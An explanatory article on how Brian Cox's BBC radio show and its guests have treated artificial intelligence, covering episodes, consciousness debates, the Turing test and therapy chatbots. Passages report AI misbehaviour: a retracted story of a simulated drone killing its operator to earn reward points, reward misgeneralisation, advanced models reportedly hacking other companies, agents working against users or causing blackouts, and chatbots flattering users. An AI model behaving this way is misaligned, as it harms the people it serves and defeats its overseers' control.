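# Brian Cox and artificial intelligence on The Infinite Monkey Cage and in his other BBC programmes

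## What is The Infinite Monkey Cage, and how often has it dealt with AI?

*The Infinite Monkey Cage* is a science and comedy panel show on BBC Radio 4. The physicist Brian Cox and the comedian Robin Ince presented it from 30 November 2009 until the end of 2025. Its name comes from the infinite monkey theorem, the idea that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random for ever would eventually type the works of Shakespeare. Cox and Ince made 214 episodes in 34 series. Two episodes were entirely about artificial intelligence (AI): "Artificial Intelligence" in January 2016 and "How I is AI?" in November 2023. Six more approached it through another subject, such as big data or cyberwarfare.

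The two AI episodes make up just under one per cent of the 214. Black holes have also had two episodes, and insects have had five, including one about both flies and bats. The AI episodes are numbers 70 and 170, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them, in November 2022. Other lists of the show give different totals, but AI's share is about one per cent in each. *Jessica Fostekew to host Infinite Monkey Cage* (Bennett, 2026), an article on the comedy news site Chortle, gives 207 episodes up to Ince's departure, and British Comedy Guide's *The Infinite Monkey Cage* gives 202 in 32 series.

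### How an episode works

Three guests normally join the two presenters in front of a live audience. Two are usually scientists who work on the episode's subject, and the third is usually a comedian, who takes the subject less seriously and often asks the basic question that the experts have skipped. Many recordings take place in the BBC's Radio Theatre in London, but the show has also gone to the Glastonbury festival, the Jodrell Bank observatory and the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park.

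The radio version fills a 30-minute slot. Since 2013, a podcast has carried a longer cut, typically a little over 40 minutes. The podcast of the 2016 AI episode runs 43 minutes and 14 seconds, so radio-only listeners missed about 13 minutes of the discussion.

The format leaves little time for a long argument. Five people sharing half an hour get six minutes each, less the time taken by laughter and the theme tune. To argue properly that a machine more intelligent than people might escape their control, a guest has to explain what intelligence means, why the machine would pursue something its makers did not want, why they could not simply switch it off, and how soon any of this might happen. Another guest can interrupt at any of those steps, and a comedian is expected to interrupt with jokes. Jessica Fostekew, the comedian who now co-presents the show, described her part in it as "the curious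 clown and chaos bringer" when the BBC announced her appointment.

Cox is a particle physicist and could answer most of the questions in an episode on the Higgs boson, but on AI he mostly asks them. A presenter may put a view to a guest to hear it rebutted, so a worried or sceptical question from Cox on air is weak evidence of what he believes. Interviews in which Cox answers the questions are better evidence.

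The show can still handle a serious danger. Five weeks after the 2016 AI episode, in the same series, Cox and Ince devoted a programme to climate change. According to the BBC's summary, reproduced in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Infinite Monkey Cage*, it would examine the evidence for warming, how we know that people are responsible, and what could stop it. Climate scientists could draw on a large body of measurements, whereas the AI panel had to start by asking what intelligence is.

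The programme has also joked about catastrophes, though often distant ones. In September 2023 Cox and Ince released a compilation from the archive about the apocalypse. According to the summary in Play Podcasts' *The Infinite Monkey Cage*, the actor Steve Martin was happy to burn to a crisp when the Sun explodes, and the astrophysicist Katie Mack wanted to be there when everything ends. Those jokes are easy to make about events billions of years away. AI is more awkward to joke about, because experts disagree about whether it is dangerous at all, and those who think it is may expect the danger within the audience's lifetime.

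### The episodes that bear on AI

The BBC publishes a short description of each episode, which the table uses to show what the panel set out to ask. The descriptions for 2016 to 2018 come from My Podcast Data. Those for the later programmes come from BBC Radio 4's *The Future of Humanity* and *The Cyber Codebreakers*, and the BBC's *How I is AI?*. For "Mind-reading Computers", the table gives only the subject in the title.

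| Episode | Date | Guests | Question put |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial Intelligence" | 11 January 2016 | Anil Seth (neuroscientist), Alan Winfield (roboticist), Jo Brand (comedian) | How close are we to a truly intelligent machine, how do we define intelligence, and what moral issues might such machines bring? |
| "Are We Living in a Simulation?" | 31 July 2017 | Nick Bostrom (philosopher), Anil Seth, Phill Jupitus (comedian) | What are the chances that our world is a simulation run by an advanced civilisation, and how would we know? |
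| "The Mind v the Brain" | 7 August 2017 | Uta Frith and Sophie Scott (neuroscientists), Katy Brand (comedian) | Is the mind just a product of the brain's biology, and would a mind emerge from a complete simulation of a brain? |
| "Big Data" | 16 July 2018 | Hannah Fry (mathematician), Timandra Harkness (science writer), Danny Wallace (comedian and writer) | How big is big data, where does it come from, and should we worry about it? |
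| "The Future of Humanity" | 14 January 2019 | Martin Rees (Astronomer Royal), Cathy Ashton (politician), Chris Addison (comedian) | Can science solve humanity's biggest problems, "from Climate Change to the rise of AI"? |
| "How I is AI?" | Podcast 22 November 2023, broadcast 25 November | Hannah Fry, Kate Devlin (computer scientist), Rufus Hound (comedian) | How intelligent is the most intelligent AI, which professions might it enter, and how will it change society and our relationships? |
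| "The Cyber Codebreakers" | 13 November 2024 | Victoria Baines and Richard Benham (cyber experts), Alan Davies (comedian) | How are cyber-attacks and the defences against them changing, and what is their future? |
| "Mind-reading Computers" | November 2025 | Anne Vanhoestenberghe (biomedical engineer), Luke Bashford (neuroscientist), Phil Wang (comedian) | Subject: computers that read minds |

Which episodes count as dealing with AI is partly a matter of judgement. "Big Data" is the weakest entry, since its description does not mention AI. It is in the table because many AI systems learn from the kind of information the panel discussed, the records that people leave behind in daily life. "The Mind v the Brain" is included because its closing question, about a simulated brain, concerns machines, although the title suggests a programme about biology.

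The evidence that "The Cyber Codebreakers" dealt with AI comes from a guest's employer. The BBC's summary of the episode covers topics such as phishing and trojan horses (malicious programs disguised as harmless ones). But according to *The Cyber Code Breakers* (2024), from the British Foreign Policy Group (BFPG), Baines joined the show to consider how AI and quantum computing will affect cyberwarfare and cyberdefence. The BFPG is a think tank where Baines is a senior research fellow.

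AI does not appear in the summaries of two other programmes whose titles might suggest it. "GCHQ" (August 2018), recorded at the British signals intelligence agency, covered codebreaking from the Enigma machine to the digital era. BBC Radio 4's *How to Build a Bionic Human* (February 2019) covered artificial limbs and organs.

The BBC's summaries give some idea of how much the programmes were meant to deal with danger. The BBC promised "moral and ethical issues" in the 2016 programme and the "pros and cons" of AI in the 2023 one, when it also joked about AI presenters who were wittier and smarter than the real ones and knew more particle physics. Neither summary mentions human extinction. The BBC came closest in 2019, when it listed the rise of AI alongside climate change as one of the great problems that science might help to solve. However, a summary is a poor guide to what a panel goes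 on to discuss.

The episodes survive mainly as audio, in a podcast feed for which Play Podcasts lists 240 items, including compilations, and in Penguin's eight audiobook collections of *The Infinite Monkey Cage*. The BBC's short descriptions also survive, but they include only the questions, not the answers. When an episode is known only from its description, a guest's position has to be inferred from what they published or said elsewhere at around the same time, which doesn't establish what they said in the episode.

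### Terms that come up in the debate

Machine intelligence, or AI, is the ability of a computer system to do what would take intelligence in a person. The term covers systems as different as chess programs and chatbots, but much of the disagreement about AI concerns narrower ideas.

In the *Turing test*, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges text messages with a person and a machine without seeing either. The machine does well if the questioner cannot tell which is which. For the 2023 episode, the BBC asked whether we will "fail a Turing test while our phone passes it". A person can fail because the questioner picks whichever one seems human, and a dull or evasive person can seem less human than the machine.

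A *large language model* is a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots are built on such models. By 2023 much of the audience could have tried one at home, which is the main reason a panel that year faced a different subject from the 2016 panel.

*Superintelligence* means a machine intelligence that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A program that can only play chess does not count, no matter how well it plays.

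An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of what humanity could otherwise have become. The second part includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Job losses, fraud and biased decisions by computers may do serious harm without being existential risks, and someone can worry a good deal about AI while thinking only of harms like these.

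*Machine consciousness* is the possibility that a machine has experiences. This is separate from intelligent behaviour, since a chatbot might pass the Turing test without feeling anything, and a mouse presumably feels pain though it couldn't take the test. A superintelligence could also be dangerous without being conscious, because what it does to people depends on its behaviour. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a guest in 2016 and 2017, has kept working on the question. In the Royal Institution podcast *The science of consciousness*, he discusses how likely AI is ever to become conscious. His essay on the same subject, "The mythology of conscious AI", won the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition.

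### Who presents the show now

Neither of the original presenters is on the current series. When Ince resigned in December 2025, he told the audience at a recording that the BBC considered his off-air opinions, including his support for trans people, a problem, according to Bennett. Bennett also reports the BBC's reply that Ince, as a freelancer, did not have to meet the impartiality rules for staff who present flagship programmes, but that everyone working for it must respect civility in public discourse and not bring the BBC into disrepute. Cox and Ince's last episode together was the 2025 Christmas special, about six weeks after "Mind-reading Computers" opened their final series.

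Adam Rutherford, a science journalist and broadcaster, and Jessica Fostekew are the guest presenters of the series that began on 15 October 2026. Both had already been guests on the show, Rutherford as early as its fourth episode, in December 2009, and Fostekew twice in 2024.

Cox's absence has a more ordinary explanation than Ince's. The BBC said that Cox was "away on tour", called the replacements guest presenters, and gave no date for his return. In the announcement, Cox joked that the programme was in safe hands with Fostekew and "Ernest Rutherford", the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. Bennett first reported that the guest presenters would host a single programme, then corrected the article to say that they would host the whole series. Bennett still calls Cox the regular host, which fits the BBC's wording, but neither description guarantees that he will return.

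The new presenters have not yet covered AI. Moon FM, a podcast directory, lists seven episodes from 15 October to 26 November 2026, on the first Britons, nothingness, ghosts, leaves, guano, swearing and hibernation.

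## How did the programme treat AI before ChatGPT?

Between 2016 and 2019, *The Infinite Monkey Cage* mostly treated AI as a future technology. Of the four episodes below, only "Big Data" was mainly about technology already in use. The descriptions of the guests' positions come from their own articles, talks and interviews, not from recordings of the episodes.

### "Artificial Intelligence" (January 2016)

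The two scientists on the panel, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, had both written about a machine takeover for *The Guardian* in 2014 and reached different conclusions. Both discussed the *singularity*, the point at which a self-improving AI would exceed human understanding and control. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, Winfield (2014) accused people who worried about it of giving one possibility a great deal of attention before any evidence favoured it over others. If someone asks you to imagine that we invent faster-than-light travel within a century, then describes all the terrible ways people might misuse it, you end up wanting to stop the research and forgetting about climate change, though nobody has given you a reason to expect the invention.

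The comparison is a little unfair, because known physics rules out travel faster than light but not a machine cleverer than a person. Companies were also already spending money to try to build one. Google bought the AI company DeepMind for £400 million that year, as Seth pointed out in *Should we fear the technological singularity?* (2014).

Seth was replying to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had just told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Seth wrote that the robots of the day could hardly vacuum a living room, but that a takeover would be so serious that even a small chance of one justified working out how likely it was and how to prevent it. He also doubted whether a machine could pursue its own goals without a body or consciousness. So neither scientist thought a takeover was likely, and the panel included no researcher who did.

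### Winfield on who answers for a robot

On the moral issues listed in the BBC's *Artificial Intelligence*, Winfield's main position was that the duties fall on people. In September 2010 he was one of a group of engineers, lawyers, social scientists and artists who met at a retreat run by two British research councils and drafted five rules for robotics. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint them from the online version of 2011. In plain words they are:

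1. Nobody should design a robot mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured things, and nobody should use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
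5. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

The group wrote these partly to replace the three laws of the novelist Isaac Asimov, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov's laws don't work in practice, because no robot could know every way a person might be harmed. More fundamentally, the group objected that Asimov addressed his laws to robots, when a law can bind only the people who design, sell and use them. For the fifth rule, the group preferred the British system for cars, which have a registered keeper, to the one for cats and dogs, which at the time did not.

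The second rule determines who is to blame when something goes wrong, but not whether that person could have prevented it. Boden and colleagues accept that a robot may learn, and that users may make it do things its designers did not foresee, but they still hold a human responsible. That works well for a care robot that leaks someone's medical records. It is less useful in the case that worried Hawking, where there might be no one left to hold responsible.

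Winfield had also tried to put some ethics into a robot, which he thought impossible until 2014. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes what changed his mind. His team gave a small robot an internal simulator. Every half second, it ran through about 30 possible next actions and estimated how dangerous each would be for the robot and for a second robot that stood in for a person. When the stand-in headed for a marked danger zone, which represented a hole, the ethical robot always left its own path to intercept it. When the team added a second stand-in that was also in danger, the robot often dithered, because it could change its decision every half second. On the first run it saved neither, though it could easily have reached one.

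Four months after the broadcast, Winfield sent written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. In this document, *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, he called many public fears of robots and AI misplaced, but he also told MPs that AI needed more urgent attention than it was getting. He gave two technical reasons for distrusting AI in anything critical to safety, such as a driverless car:

- Engineers normally verify a system on the assumption that its behaviour will stay the same. A system that learns changes its behaviour, so the check no longer holds.
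- An artificial neural network, a program loosely modelled on brain cells, gives no usable account of why it made a decision. Winfield thought this "black box problem" might never be solved for such networks.

He suggested that driverless cars might need an equivalent of the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which investigates British plane crashes. This evidence has held up better than the comparison with faster-than-light travel, because large language models are also neural networks and the difficulty Winfield described in 2016 applied to ChatGPT.

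Winfield has, if anything, become more certain that robots will not take over. In February 2017 he was the guest on another Radio 4 programme, *The Life Scientific*, and the BBC's *Alan Winfield on Robots* (2017) summed up his view as that robots would not take over, "at least not any time soon". He dropped that qualification in a talk in Swindon in June 2025. Answering a question on one of his own slides, he said that AI itself was not an existential threat and that he feared human stupidity much more. He did tell the audience to worry about the electricity and water that AI uses, the badly paid workers who label its training data and screen violent material, and its usefulness to criminals.

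Winfield compared the 50,000 watts that DeepMind's AlphaGo reportedly drew when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with about one watt for Lee. The figure for Lee is too low. He burned some 170 kilocalories in a two-hour match, which is nearly 100 watts, so AlphaGo used about 500 times as much power as he did.

### Seth on intelligence and consciousness

Seth's 2014 article already treated intelligence as only part of being human, alongside having a body and having experiences. He has since made the distinction much sharper. In his prize essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, published in January 2026, he defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by flexible means, and he associates intelligence with doing and consciousness with being. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of consciousness, that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like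 to be that creature. He gave the same definition in November 2025 on a panel that Cox chaired, recorded in the Francis Crick Institute's *What is consciousness?* (2025).

Seth thinks people conflate the two because they go together in humans and because fluent language makes such a strong impression. His example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It works rather like a chatbot internally, yet Seth knows of nobody who has claimed that it is conscious.

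In the essay, Seth mainly criticises *computational functionalism*, on several grounds. This is the idea that running the right computation is enough to produce consciousness, whatever the hardware. If it is true, a computer could in principle be conscious.

Seth starts with the brain, which lacks the separation between software and hardware that lets the same computer program run on different machines. Some neurons, for instance, appear to fire in order to clear away waste from their own metabolism. In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons replace a brain piece by piece with silicon parts that do exactly the same job. If the person's mind would survive, it cannot depend on what the brain is made of. Seth replies that the operation is impossible, because a perfect substitute for one of those neurons would also need a metabolism. A defender of the thought experiment could answer that the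 silicon part need only copy the activity that matters for the mind, but the two sides disagree about which activity that is.

Another difference is that an algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, whereas a living brain has to keep itself going continuously. Seth also argues that simulating something does not usually create it. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation.

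Seth himself proposes that consciousness depends on life, a view philosophers call *biological naturalism*. The brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. Seth thinks the most basic of these predictions concern the body, such as its heart rate and blood oxygen, because the brain's first job is to keep the body alive. Emotions and moods are how regulating the body feels from the inside, and the drive behind this regulation, which silicon lacks, extends down to the metabolism of single cells. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument for this, that most researchers disagree with him, and that machines built on other principles might one day be conscious.

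*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a post on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, is a detailed reply to the academic version of Seth's case, which is forthcoming in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. The post draws on responses from other researchers. One of them, Leonard Dung, reduces the argument for biological naturalism to two premises, that only living things can have a certain feature and that consciousness requires it. Seth offers several candidates for this feature, including the kind of prediction described above and the way living cells continually rebuild themselves.

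The second premise is the main problem. Matthias Michel points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also regulate themselves in the way Seth describes, and that people keep breathing and fighting infections under general anaesthetic. So these processes do not distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones. Steve Fleming, who appeared with Seth on Cox's panel, makes a similar objection with Nicholas Shea. Eric Schwitzgebel disputes the first premise, arguing that a robot could rebuild itself too.

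The reply weakens Seth's positive theory more than his doubts about computers. Its author is also sceptical of computational functionalism, but thinks that rejecting it does not rule out conscious AI, because other theories of consciousness could allow a machine to be conscious without being alive. Seth's essay gives good reasons not to assume that ChatGPT feels anything, but it does not show that consciousness requires life.

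Seth's view has changed little since. In an interview with Lawfare in August 2026 he called it extremely unlikely that AI on silicon chips could have experiences, and said that good evidence for computational functionalism would change his mind. He was more worried about AI that merely seems conscious, because people might grant it rights, or come to feel that switching it off was murder, just when they most needed to control it. He mentioned that advanced models had been hacking into other companies in the preceding weeks. In 2014 he had wondered whether a machine could really act for itself without consciousness, and the models he described in 2026 appeared to do so, though he still thought they almost certainly felt nothing.

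### "Are We Living in a Simulation?" (July 2017)

Seth came back eighteen months later to join the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had published his simulation argument in 2003. It imagines civilisations so advanced that they could run *ancestor-simulations*, detailed computer simulations of their own history, complete with the people in it. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, sets out three alternatives, at least one of which he thinks must be true:

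1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches that stage.
2. Civilisations that do reach it are extremely unlikely to run many such simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting people. Let p be the share of civilisations that reach the ability to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of such simulations that each of them runs. For every real history there are then, on average, pN simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, the share of all people who live in simulations is

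f = pN / (pN + 1)

Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand gets that far (p = 0.001) and that each of those runs a million simulations (N = 1,000,000). Then pN = 1,000, which means a thousand simulated histories for every real one, and f = 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. For f to be small, pN has to be well below one. If the same civilisations ran only ten simulations each, f would be about 1 per cent. So either p is tiny (the first alternative), N is tiny among the civilisations that get that far (the second), or nearly everyone is simulated.

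Bostrom argues that if nearly everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, we probably are too. Simulated people could not tell that they were simulated, so he thinks we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone with those experiences. A common objection is that we might be living before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom agrees that we might, but if everybody concluded that, almost everybody would be wrong.

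Bostrom also answers the objection that no computer could simulate a whole universe. He says the simulators would only need to make the world convincing to the people inside, as a computer game draws only what the player can see. He expects a superintelligent AI to fill in the details when somebody looks. The argument is therefore partly about AI, though the episode's title suggests physics or philosophy.

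Bostrom gives a "substantial probability" to the idea that we live in a simulation, but he does not claim that we do. He declines to name a figure and thinks that people who find one of the three alternatives obvious are usually overconfident. The first alternative is somewhat relevant to AI risk. If we learned that some danger destroys practically every advanced civilisation, extinction would become more likely and a simulation less so.

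The formula leaves out the premise that the simulated people have experiences. Bostrom states this openly in his original paper, as the assumption that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Seth complains that Bostrom then takes it for granted. If it is false, we could not be in a simulation, however large N is, because we are conscious and the simulated people would not be.

The premise also limits how confident anyone can be that we live in a simulation. Someone who gave the premise a one in five chance of being true, and accepted the 99.9 per cent figure if it was, would put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20 per cent by the simplest calculation. We have to be nearly certain of a theory of consciousness that Seth rejects to reach Bostrom's third alternative. The show returned to this premise a week later, in "The Mind v the Brain".

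### "Big Data" (July 2018)

The next summer's panel, which included the mathematician Hannah Fry and the science writer Timandra Harkness, discussed information that companies and governments already held. The programme asked whether we should worry about it and, in British Comedy Guide's words, "what wisdom lies hidden within it". Much of the worry is that a company or public body can use records of what people buy, read and search for to decide how to treat them, and they may not know which records counted. The machine involved need not be conscious, or even especially clever. Winfield's evidence to MPs two years earlier had raised the same difficulty from an engineer's point of view, asking how anyone could investigate an AI system's reasoning after it made a disastrous decision. He added that very large sets of training data make such systems even harder to verify.

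### "The Future of Humanity" (January 2019)

The panel that discussed AI alongside climate change had no AI specialist. Martin Rees is a cosmologist, and Cathy Ashton had been the European Union's foreign policy chief. Rees had thought about AI for years, though, and co-founded Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

Rees considered biotechnology a greater risk than AI in *On the Future*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his 2018 book of the same name. He has long argued that a small group, or a single mistake in a laboratory, could start an epidemic. In early 2019, dangerous viruses and the tools for altering them already existed, while superintelligence was still hypothetical.

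Rees also worried about more ordinary AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that automation would make it harder for Africa and the Middle East to develop economically, and suggested that growing inequality might be the most underappreciated global risk. He ranked the dangers much as Winfield had in 2014, when Winfield said that talk of the singularity was distracting people from the risks of climate change and bioterrorism. Rees, however, had helped to set up a research centre that took the singularity seriously enough to study it.

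## How did the programme treat AI after ChatGPT?

Cox and Ince released "How I is AI?" in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT became public and three weeks after the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In 2016 the BBC had asked how close anyone was to building an intelligent machine, but by 2023 it mostly asked what would happen as people used the ones they had. The views attributed here to the two experts, Hannah Fry and Kate Devlin, come from their articles and interviews, not from a recording of the episode.

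### The questions of 2016 and 2023

The 2016 panel considered how to define intelligence and what moral issues intelligent machines "might bring", in the BBC's words. In its 2023 summary, the BBC left out the question of definition and asked whether we would have AI therapists, doctors, lawyers, carers or even politicians. These are better questions for a panel show than the nature of intelligence, because researchers can test some of them.

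The older question, "Just how intelligent is the most intelligent AI?", still matters. It has no single answer, because a model can solve a hard mathematical problem and then invent a reference to a book.

The experts also changed, from a roboticist and a neuroscientist to Fry, a mathematician and broadcaster, and Devlin, a computer scientist who studies how people react to technology. Devlin took her first degree in archaeology and wrote *Turned On* (2018), a book about sex and robots, according to King's College London's *Kate Devlin*.

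In 2010, when few people owned a machine that could hold a conversation, Winfield and his colleagues wrote a rule against using an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users. This moral issue had become much more pressing by 2023, because companies were selling chatbots as friends and lovers.

Radio listeners also heard more of the discussion than in 2016. British Comedy Guide lists the Saturday broadcast at 45 minutes and the Monday repeat at 30.

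### Devlin on the extinction warnings

Devlin had stated her view of the danger five months before the episode. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that on 30 May more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

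Devlin (2023), in *Rogue Drones and Tall Tales*, replied ten days later that superintelligence was nowhere near and might never come. She suggested that a cynic might see a commercial motive in a leading company's call for a moratorium, and asked where the signatories' concern had been while they were building the technology. That question is reasonable to ask Altman but less fair to Hinton, who had just left Google, and having a motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false.

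Devlin did want regulation, but for harms that already existed. Her examples were facial recognition that discriminates, poorly paid "ghost workers" who label data and screen violent images, hazardous mining for rare earth minerals, and the 360,000 gallons of water a day used to cool a medium-sized data centre. Winfield has similar worries about AI.

Her article also explains the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. That June most British daily papers carried a US Air Force colonel's story about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying targets and killed its operator because he kept forbidding it to attack. The story was untrue, and a retraction followed, but Devlin thought it a good illustration. Somebody had given the imaginary drone a badly worded order, and it was neither conscious nor malicious. King Midas made the same mistake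 when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

Better wording would not always help. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding good results, and a system may learn to pursue something that only happened to coincide with the reward. In her explanation, Devlin also conceded a good deal to the people she was criticising, most of whom do not expect an evil or conscious machine either. They disagree with her mainly about how soon a machine might be capable enough for such a mistake to be catastrophic. Devlin was content for the government to keep "one eye on the distant future".

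Three years later, Devlin sounded no more worried about extinction. In *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel*, a July 2026 interview in Byline Times, she said that the main story about AI had once been a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, and that this had "moved on" to job losses. She was describing what people talk about, which does not determine how great the danger is.

She also called large language models "bullshit machines", designed to produce something plausible whether or not it is true. That fairly describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train models further on problems with answers they can check, such as mathematics and computer code, and give no reward for a plausible wrong answer. So a model can be very capable and still make things up.

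Devlin did express some concern about control in that interview. Using AI *agents*, which carry out tasks for their users, means giving up some human control, and she said this sometimes works very well and sometimes produces scare stories. But most of what she said about control concerned ordinary users, who have to find out how to switch off AI that companies switch on by default. In a survey her institute at King's published that month, 42 per cent of people said they limited their use of AI because of privacy and security concerns, and 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI altogether.

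### Relationships with machines

Devlin is relaxed about people who love their chatbots. She compares the attachment to a crush on a celebrity or a character in a novel, and traces the wish for an artificial partner back to the Greek myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who fell in love with a statue he had made. Plutopia News Network's *Kate Devlin* summarises an interview from around March 2026 in which she said that AI cannot love people back but that their feelings for it are real. The new element is that the chatbot replies. Devlin told Byline Times that people had begun telling her, for the first time, that they know AI companions aren't real but that theirs is.

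Dear reports in *Cuddling up to the computer* that the UK's AI Security Institute found a third of its sample of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and nearly one in ten of the whole sample did so every week. Devlin cites 4 per cent for daily emotional use, which would be more than two million people.

Devlin accepts that chatbots have contributed to some deaths, but calls these "edge cases", a tiny number beside the many millions of users who have no trouble. But nobody outside the companies knows the proportion. She acknowledges that researchers cannot get the companies' data and have to rely on discussion forums and users' reports. People who are happy with a companion, or who have come to depend on it, may describe it more favourably than their families would.

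Fry is more uneasy. She set out her views in February 2026, in connection with *AI Confidential*, her three-part series for BBC Two. That was more than two years after the episode, so they are only a rough guide to what she thought in 2023. In the first programme she visits Jacob Von Lier, who lives in the Netherlands and has an AI girlfriend. In BBC Science Focus' *I don't think it's that weird*, Fry said that she would not want an AI romance herself but that the mild version, a kind of interactive romantic fiction, did not sound bad. At the other extreme, she said, someone might believe that the AI was a humanlike being and give up every other relationship for it.

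Fry is most afraid that AI could draw people away from each other. Someone who takes an argument to a chatbot is likely to come away convinced that only they were right, whereas a human therapist might ask them to consider the other side. Fry now instructs her chatbot to challenge her and tell her when she is wrong.

Fry changed her mind a little about "grief tech", which imitates the dead. When she went to meet Justin Harrison, who makes such a system, she thought it was irresponsible to sell it to people at such a vulnerable moment. Her own father had died a couple of months earlier, and she ended up crying on camera. She can now imagine the technology helping in the worst stage of grief, though perhaps not permanently.

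### Fry on agents and a takeover

Asked whether the bots would take over the world, Fry joked, "Not if I have anything to do with it!" She said an agent that books your holiday will have to deal with a travel company's agent, which may not act in your interest. Because so much infrastructure depends on the internet, she also thought there was a real risk of catastrophe, such as an agent shutting down the power to Spain. She added that the companies developing agents know about the risk and are trying to design around it.

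In a blackout of that kind, people would lose control without anything like a robot uprising. Fry therefore takes loss of control, one of the main ideas behind the extinction warnings, more seriously than her joke suggests, although she does not say that people might die out. She also thinks AI could bring nuclear fusion, unlimited clean water and cures for all diseases. She describes that future as just as much a fantasy as a takeover, but says it is "on the table".

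Fry presents Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, which connects her to one of the companies concerned. She is still willing to talk about catastrophe, which suggests that the connection has not silenced her, but listeners should know about it when she vouches for the companies' efforts.

### Can a machine pass a Turing test that people fail?

The BBC's joke about our phones passing a Turing test while we fail it has proved a fair prediction. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recruited 284 people, some of them students at the University of California, San Diego, and the rest from an online panel. Each judge chatted to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. Judges who could not tell the difference would choose the machine as the human half the time.

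| Machine | Instructed to play a character? | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Judges had to choose between GPT-4.5 and a real person, so the model's score of 73 per cent means that they picked the person only 27 per cent of the time. In 1950 Turing predicted that, by the end of the century, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. His prediction came true a quarter of a century late, with the judges scoring far below 70 per cent.

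GPT-4.5 did this only after Jones and Bergen told it to behave like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without those instructions, its score halved. The judges mostly made small talk, so they were testing whether a machine could seem like a person. At the bottom of the table, GPT-4o seemed no more human than ELIZA, a 1960s program that turns the user's own words back into questions, even though GPT-4o is vastly more capable.

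The experiment is relevant to Devlin's and Fry's subject because if most people can't recognise a machine after five minutes, a dishonest company or a criminal can pass one off as a friend. It doesn't show whether GPT-4.5 could pass as human for an hour with an expert, or whether the model feels anything.

### Can AI be a therapist?

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth College team had trained on therapy conversations written by experts. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to receive Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

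After four weeks, people with depression who used the chatbot had improved by an average of 6.1 points on a symptom questionnaire, compared with 2.6 for those waiting to use it. The difference of 3.5 points is the best estimate of Therabot's effect, since some people get better anyway. After eight weeks the figures were 7.9 and 4.2, so the benefit lasted at least a month beyond the main treatment. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with the chatbot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

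This is good evidence that a carefully made chatbot can help such people more than a place on a waiting list, which is all many of them would otherwise get. Nobody in the trial saw a therapist, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot is as good as one. People on a waiting list also know they are getting no treatment, and disappointment may keep them from improving, which would make the chatbot seem more effective than it is.

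Heinz's team also monitored the conversations, contacted participants who seemed to be in danger, and corrected the chatbot when it gave inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Someone who confides in an ordinary chatbot has no such team watching, and the chatbot may tend to agree with them. The trial therefore does not resolve Fry's worry about general-purpose chatbots.

The BBC's last question was whether wittier AI versions could replace the presenters. When the show needed replacements in 2026, the BBC chose two people.

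### How much room did loss of control receive?

In the podcast feed, the BBC described the episode as one in which Cox and Ince "worry about how worried we should be about AI", which could cover any danger, including extinction. The fuller summary has questions about jobs, relationships and the Turing test, but nothing about a system that its makers cannot control. The question about AI politicians comes closest, but it involves people handing over power deliberately.

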